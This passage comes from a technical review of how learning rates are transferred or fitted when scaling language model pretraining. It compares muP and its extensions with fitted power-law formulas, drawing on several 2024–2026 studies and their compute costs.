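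CompleteP, which Dey and others introduced in 2025, scales each layer's contribution by 1/L instead, where L is the number of layers. At 32 layers, each contribution shrinks to about 0.03 of its original size, compared with 0.18 under the older rule. Chickering and colleagues reach the same rule by a different argument. If each layer can enlarge the total by a fraction β, the growth over L layers is about Lβ, which stays constant only if β is proportional to 1/L. With ordinary AdamW, CompleteP also raises the hidden layers' weight decay in proportion to width, which cancels the fall in their learning rate.

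Mixture-of-experts models pose a different problem, because muP's rules account for width but not for how much data each weight is trained on. These models divide some layers into separate networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. If a layer has 64 experts and uses 4 at a time, each expert is trained on about a sixteenth of the tokens.

In *Complete-muE*, Peng, Dibua and colleagues (2026) get around this by first matching an ordinary layer to a mixture in which every expert is active, using the experts' combined width, and then reducing the number of active experts. Each expert then trains on smaller batches, which calls for a lower learning rate, and on less data in total, which calls for a higher one. Both quantities shrink by the same factor, so Peng and colleagues assume the two corrections roughly cancel. In their experiments the best settings changed only slightly,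 and they recommend tuning an ordinary model once and reusing its settings for any mixture. The same rules cover layers that combine always-active experts with optional ones.

The optimizer Muon seems to need no new muP rules. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, while Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. The company Essential AI found in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) that muP's rules for AdamW worked unchanged for Muon in models of up to 3.7 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens.

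Essential AI tuned on a series of increasingly wide models instead of a single small proxy, because the best setting at a finite width n differs from its infinite-width value by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, and a coarse search adds more error. It tried an 8-by-8 grid of learning rates and weight decays on its narrowest model, then a smaller and finer grid each time it doubled the width. The final training run takes between 20% and 99% of the total compute, depending on how much certainty a developer wants. At the lower end, tuning uses four times as much compute as the final run, compared with 7% as much in the GPT-3 test.

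Chickering and colleagues found that under grouped-query attention, plain muP's best learning rate changed with r, the number of query vectors that share a key. Plain muP passed the usual check that the sizes of layer outputs stay steady, but measuring the updates to the weights themselves revealed the error. Their corrected rule multiplies the learning rate of the key and value weights by (1 + √r)/2. For r = 4, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the factor is 1.5.

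Lingle had tested an extreme form of this design, in which all queries share one key, and found that the learning rate did transfer. The two results may be compatible, because the new rule gives a factor of only 2.5 for Lingle's widest model, which had 16 queries per key. Lingle searched learning rates in factor-of-four steps and could easily have missed a difference that small. Even with the corrected rule, transfer was noisy, and Chickering and colleagues suggest avoiding grouped-query attention where reliable transfer is critical. Their test across model sizes covered only 26 million to 177 million parameters, far below the sizes at which developers use the design.

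Developers who adopt muP therefore have extra work whenever they change the architecture, because the change may need a new scaling rule. Many changes don't, but it is hard to know in advance. The most direct test is to search for the best learning rate at several widths, which uses some of the compute that muP is meant to save.

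## The case for fitting learning rates instead, and the evidence on each side

A developer who has to search for the best learning rate at several model sizes anyway could skip muP, keep the standard parametrization and fit a formula to the results. Several labs have published such formulas, and one found that its formula produced better models than muTransfer.

### How fitting works

Fitting usually has four steps:

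1. Train small models of several sizes on several amounts of text, each at a range of learning rates.
2. Find the best learning rate for each combination of size and text, often by drawing a parabola through the losses.
3. Fit a power law, η = cN^α D^β, where η is the best learning rate, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Taking logarithms gives log η = log c + α log N + β log D, so ordinary linear regression finds c, α and β.
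4. Put the large model's N and D into the formula.

The Chinese company StepFun did this on an unusually large scale. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models, which took nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. They varied the batch size along with the learning rate and arrived at two formulas, known as the Step Law:

η = 1.79 N^−0.713 D^0.307

B = 0.58 D^0.571

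B is the batch size in tokens, and N excludes embeddings. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues kept this case out of the fit and trained 120 models to find its true optimum. The Step Law's loss was within 0.09% of the lowest they found, while earlier formulas from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Microsoft gave losses just under 1% above it.

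The table compares these formulas with a later one from Shanghai AI Laboratory. C is training compute.

| Lab | Best learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.003239 − 0.0001395 log N | depends on the loss |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 0.3188 C^−0.125 | 0.292 C^0.3271 |
| Microsoft, 2024 | proportional to N^−0.23 D^−0.32 | no formula |
| StepFun, 2025 | 1.79 N^−0.713 D^0.307 | 0.58 D^0.571 |
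| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026 | proportional to N^−0.22 D^−0.35 | fixed at 4 million tokens |

If the amount of training text quadruples, StepFun's formula raises the learning rate by about half, while Shanghai's lowers it by almost 40%. One likely reason is that StepFun's batches grow with the amount of text. Larger batches give less noisy updates, which usually allows a higher learning rate.

The best peak learning rate also depends on the schedule. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) points out that the Step Law predicts only the peak for a schedule that always ends at a learning rate of 0.00001. When Li and colleagues ended at a tenth of the peak instead, the best peak was lower. A developer therefore can't safely use a formula from a lab that trains its models differently.

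Extrapolation is the other risk. If the logarithm in OpenAI's rule is the natural one, the learning rate reaches zero at about 12 billion parameters, so the rule can't be used for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A power law never reaches zero, but *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) notes that studies of this type typically assume a power law and fit its coefficients. muP's rules for width at least come from a theory of what happens as models grow.

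### The Shanghai comparison

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the most direct comparison of fitting and muTransfer. The team trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using each method to set the learning rate.

To fit the formula, the team trained four smaller models, with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, at six or seven constant learning rates each. These runs lasted about 120 billion tokens. Under the resulting formula, doubling the parameters lowers the best learning rate by 14%, and doubling the training text lowers it by 22%.

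Only the exponents in the published formula are safe to use. With its constant of 38.4588, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00004 for 4 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. The team's own table lists 0.000555, about fifteen times higher, so the constant must be meant for other units or contain an error. The exponent for model size agrees with the table.

For muTransfer, the team searched for the learning rate and the initial weight scale on proxy models with 2 billion parameters. It used a version of muP extended with rules for experts, depth, weight decay and the amount of training text.

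Models trained with the fitted learning rate did better at both sizes. After training on a further 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model with the fitted rate scored 43.51% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 42.23% with muTransfer. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, it scored 42.81% against 40.58%. The team reports the 12-billion-parameter results only as curves, which show the fitted model ahead throughout.

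The team's explanation is that modern models no longer have the problem muP was designed to solve. The team's models normalize queries and keys before comparing them, a step known as QK-norm. Under the standard parametrization, attention scores grew uncontrollably with width only without this step. AdamW's updates were also about the same size in every layer. Searching for a separate learning rate for each of four parts of the model barely improved the loss.

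But the rates it found in that search look partly like muP's:

| Part of the model | Best rate at width 256 | Best rate at width 768 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and normalization | 0.00105 | 0.000378 | 0.36 |
| Output | 0.000692 | 0.000286 | 0.41 |
| Experts and router | 0.000762 | 0.000489 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings | 0.00195 | 0.00105 | 0.54 |

muP's rule for hidden and output weights would give a ratio of 0.33 when the width triples. The attention weights come close to this, and at the three widths in between they stay within 15% of the rule. The embeddings prefer a higher rate than the other parts, also as muP would have it, although their best value jumps around too much to show a trend. These models got deeper as well as wider, so width may not be the only cause. The search suggests that muP gets some of the best rates roughly right, but that using them gains very little over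 this range of sizes.

The narrow range of widths is also the main reason not to conclude from the comparison that muP is the worse method in general. The 4-billion-parameter model was only 1.5 times as wide as its proxy and the 12-billion-parameter model only twice as wide, compared with 16 times in the GPT-3 test. muP's width rule therefore changed the hidden-layer learning rate by a factor of two at most. Even if the rule were completely wrong, an error of that size would probably have little effect on the loss. In Lingle's 10-billion-parameter runs, a learning rate four times the best one tested raised the loss by only 0.002.

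So the gap in scores probably comes more from the proxy search or the added rules. The team didn't train a model with plain muP, which would have helped separate these causes, and it reports no repeat runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. The result is evidence against one extended recipe, and good evidence that a single well-chosen learning rate is enough for a modern mixture-of-experts model of this size.

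### What muTransfer saves

In the Shanghai test, fitting the learning rate formula took more compute than training the largest model it was used for. Multiplying active parameters per token by the number of tokens gives about 7.3 × 10^20 for the 26 runs behind the formula and 6.5 × 10^20 for the final 12-billion-parameter run. muTransfer also took substantial compute, since a single proxy run used about 9% as much as that final run. A lab that trains many similar models can reuse a fitted formula, which makes fitting more attractive to large developers than it would be for a single model.

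*Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean internet company Kakao, combined the two methods. It used muP to transfer the learning rate across widths and a fitted law to extend it to training on more text. The target was a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token, trained with the Muon optimizer on 10 trillion tokens.

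muP alone could not have done this cheaply, because the best learning rate also depends on the amount of text. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, consider it muP's most significant limitation that the proxy has to train on the same dataset as the target. By Kim and colleagues' estimate, testing five learning rates for 10 trillion tokens would take about half as much compute as the final run, even on a proxy a tenth of the target's size.

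They instead trained a proxy with 3.3 billion active parameters, a quarter as wide as the target, for about 500 billion tokens at each of five learning rates. Every 10 billion tokens, they estimated the best learning rate up to that point. The best rate fell steadily as training went on. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the rate and the token count, and extrapolating to 10 trillion tokens, gave a rate of 0.000385.

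The five proxy runs took 64.8 ZFLOPs, where one ZFLOP is 10^21 arithmetic operations. Fitting across model sizes as well would have required training wider models, which would have taken another 240.3 ZFLOPs. muP therefore reduced the compute needed for the search by a factor of 4.7.

It is less clear how large the search was relative to the final run. Kim and colleagues put the final run at about 98 times the compute of all the proxy runs together. By that figure, tuning cost about 1% of the final run, and the full grid would have cost about 5%. But their model sizes imply something else:

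- One proxy run comes to 3.3 billion × 500 billion = 1.65 × 10^21.
- The final run comes to 17 billion × 10 trillion = 1.7 × 10^23, or 103 times as much as one proxy run.
- Five proxy runs are therefore about 5% of the final run, and the full grid about 22%.

The reported factor of 98 probably compares the final run with a single proxy run. If so, Kakao's tuning took a share of compute close to the 7% in the GPT-3 test, and muP saved compute equal to about a sixth of the final run's, which is more than the reported percentages imply.

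There is less evidence that 0.000385 was the right learning rate. Kim and colleagues tested transfer across an eightfold range of widths, but trained each model on only 1.3 billion tokens. A longer test, on 100 billion tokens, covered only a doubling of width. The actual transfer spanned a fourfold increase in width and a twentyfold increase in training text.

They also checked the token law by fitting it to results up to 350 billion tokens and predicting the best learning rate at around 500 billion. All five predictions were too high, by an average of 4.4%. Extending the slope of that early fit to 10 trillion tokens gives a learning rate of about 0.0005, roughly a third higher than the one Kakao used. An error of that size may matter little, but it shows how much a long extrapolation depends on where the data stop.

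The final run had no spikes in the loss, and the model did well for its compute on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Neither result shows that the learning rate was the best one, because a rate that is too low also gives a smooth loss curve, and test scores also depend on the data and the architecture. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to test other learning rates at full scale.

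### Which parts of muP matter

Some researchers accept that muP helps but think most of its rules are unnecessary. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compares muP with a standard baseline that already divides its single learning rate by the width. The four remaining differences are muP's learning rates for the embeddings and for the normalization layers, which stay constant across widths, its smaller initial output weights, and its attention rule.

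Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations at widths from 128 to 2,048. They fitted a simple formula for how loss depends on width and learning rate. Its error was about three times larger for the baseline than for muP, because the baseline's training was unstable near its best learning rate. Raising the embeddings' learning rate removed the instability and brought the baseline level with muP. Lowering it in muP made training unstable there too. When they lowered it early in a muP run, the final loss was still 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

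The conclusion that the embedding learning rate provides nearly all the benefit needs some qualification. Changing the attention rule on its own, in either direction, made the loss more sensitive to errors in the learning rate as models grew. The largest models had only about 1 billion parameters, and each setting was run only once.

u-muP makes what looks like the opposite change, since it lowers the embedding rate relative to muP. The two findings can both be right. For a model 16 times as wide, Kalra and Barkeshli's baseline divides the embedding rate by 16, u-muP divides it by 4, and muP leaves it alone. Dividing by 16 is clearly too much, but the best choice could still lie somewhere between the other two.

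Kosson, Welborn and colleagues at Amazon and the Swiss university EPFL offer a different explanation in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025). They argue that muP's theory describes only the start of training. muP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the weights do, by a factor that grows like √width. In the researchers' Llama-style models, this factor soon fell to about 1 at every width, partly because each batch held about a million tokens, far more than the width of any layer.

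Once that happens, each step should change a wide layer by the same fraction as a narrow one. Under AdamW, this fraction eventually becomes proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. muP divides η by 16 for a model 16 times as wide. With the usual weight decay, the fraction then falls by a factor of 4, so the wide model learns too slowly. Independent weight decay in effect multiplies λ by 16, which keeps ηλ and the fraction the same.

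On this account, independent weight decay cancels muP's lower learning rate for most of training, and muP acts mainly as an extra warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start. Kosson and colleagues tested this by removing muP's scaling and adding a warmup that rose exponentially. The learning rate then transferred well, although the warmup could need tuning and muP was still slightly more stable at high learning rates. A longer warmup of the common linear kind did not work as well.

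Kalra and Barkeshli object that their most stable variants transferred reliably with no weight decay at all, and that adding weight decay did not fix the least stable ones. But the two studies varied different things. Kalra and Barkeshli kept ηλ constant across widths in their main experiments, as independent weight decay does. In Kosson and colleagues' experiments, muP's scaling did not change the embedding learning rate. A developer who uses the usual weight decay and also lowers the embedding learning rate could run into both problems.

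In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already questioned whether muP was needed. They pointed out that the GPT-3 comparison gave muP a separate learning rate for each type of layer and a set of tuned multipliers, while the standard model had one learning rate for everything. When they gave both parametrizations these advantages, the standard one did better, and its 15.3-billion-parameter model beat a 26.8-billion-parameter muP model.

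muP's defenders have a good reply, which is that the winning recipe is mostly muP. For Adam, Everett and colleagues recommend a constant learning rate for the embeddings and a rate proportional to 1/width for the hidden and output layers. These are exactly the learning rates in the 2022 muP recipe. What they drop is the rest of it, such as the smaller initial output weights. Kalra and Barkeshli's improved baseline also has muP's rates for these layers. Even Kosson and colleagues call muP with independent weight decay "perfectly valid and practical".

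The reply is a stronger case for muP's learning rates than for muP as a whole. A developer can set two or three learning rates by hand in an existing training program, without the special initialization and multipliers that have made muP hard to adopt. Lavie and colleagues cite extensive experiments in which larger models do better under muP. These show that muP scales well, but not that it scales better than standard initialization with the same learning rates. In the largest direct comparison, by Everett and colleagues, muP scaled worse.
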